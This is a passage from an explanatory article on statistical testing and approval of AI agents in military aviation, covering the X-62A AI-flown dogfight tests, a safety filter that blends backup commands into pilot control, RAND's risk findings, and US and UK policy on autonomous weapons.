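| 60 million | 0.000005% | 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

Increasing the test from 299 trips to 29,956 leaves the risk at "high". Keeping soldiers off the route may achieve more. If this reduced the share of fatal failures from one in 50 to one in 5,000, 2,995 trips would be enough for "serious". The risk level determines who has to accept the risk. In US programmes, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious one needs a more senior official and a high one needs the service's acquisition executive.

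The team also has to state whether the probability applies to one vehicle or to the fleet. A 0.02% chance of a death per vehicle becomes about a 10% chance of at least one death across 500 vehicles. If an enemy can cause the failure, for example by jamming a sensor, the team has to use the failure rate under jamming and a pessimistic assumption about how often jamming will occur.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

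The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), software developers first loaded AI agents into it in early December 2022 and flew them several times over a few days. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, with two pilots aboard monitoring the aircraft and switching between agents.

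The Air Force relied on close supervision and a gradual increase in risk. Safety pilots could disengage the AI independently (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The agents flew defensive manoeuvres against crewed F-16s before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

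The teams also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Aerospace America reports that they often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. This was practical for developing agents, but it meant that no single frozen agent built up a long test record. Even if the same agent had flown all 21 flights in the same conditions without a pilot takeover, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a takeover would be 13.3% per flight.

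DARPA's programme manager told Defense News that the X-62A flights were meant to show that the team could test such agents safely. The flights are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would perform in combat. The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose how often the agents beat the human pilots, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries.

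The Air Force has since addressed the first of these gaps. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62 VISTA used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel series of tests put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tried out rules intended to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

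In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together and to prepare for combat beyond visual range. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it.

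An aircraft without a safety pilot would need an automatic replacement. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A. Their filter continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the predicted path gets closer to a limit, the filter mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's command:

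$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

The pilot has full control when λ is 0, and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely when λ is 1. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and position, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. The evidence for a learned agent comes from *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A with a related filter supervising it.

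### RAND's findings on larger military uses

Planning a campaign is a broader task than flying one aircraft. In the RAND report *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined using reinforcement learning to help commanders make a few consequential decisions in long, complex operations. They expected the Department of Defense to struggle to keep skilled staff and generate enough training data. They also expected people to distrust advice on processes too large for a human to evaluate, and they found no solution in the literature that addressed all the problems of a broad application together.

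Bunch and colleagues recommended starting with smaller problems. The fighter tests have largely done so, and RLQP offers a process for qualifying agents that perform such tasks. But DARPA's plans for teams of aircraft will bring back some of the difficulties RAND described, because more aircraft and longer engagements create far more situations to simulate.

### US and UK policy

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and regression testing after software changes (Department of Defense, 2023). Commanders and operators must use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023).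 People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways (AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*).

The directive sets no failure rate, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September and yearly reviews after that (CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). A test team should therefore check which version applies before using the 2023 text. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the revision will weaken safety protocols and human control. In June, Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

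The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI from planning to use, including verification and validation. It makes named senior officers responsible for compliance but, like the US directive, sets no general pass mark.

Internationally, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention in Geneva since 2014, but the talks have not produced a binding treaty.

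### Should statistics decide whether a system may use force?

Commanders cannot use a weapon with appropriate care if they don't know how often it hits the wrong target. Without measured failure rates, they have to rely on demonstrations, and the X-62A flights show that a successful demonstration can prove little about reliability. A written pass mark also makes it harder to approve a weapon just because a programme is late or an enemy is thought to be ahead.

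A low failure rate over thousands of attacks cannot make a particular attack lawful, because the law requires a judgement about the people and objects present at the time. A pass mark for civilian deaths could also lead commanders to treat any number below it as acceptable. Secrecy makes the figures hard for outsiders to check. If the agents are identical, a decoy that fools one may fool 1,000 on the same day, whereas 1,000 soldiers would probably not all make the same mistake.

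These are good reasons not to authorise force on a confidence bound alone, but they do not justify skipping the tests. An agent that fails too often in ordinary tests will do no better against an enemy, who can leave conditions as they are or choose worse ones. Test statistics are therefore more reliable for rejecting an agent than for approving one. They can contribute more to approving a system that shoots down missiles over open sea, where the task is narrow and few civilians are present, than to approving one that selects targets in a town.
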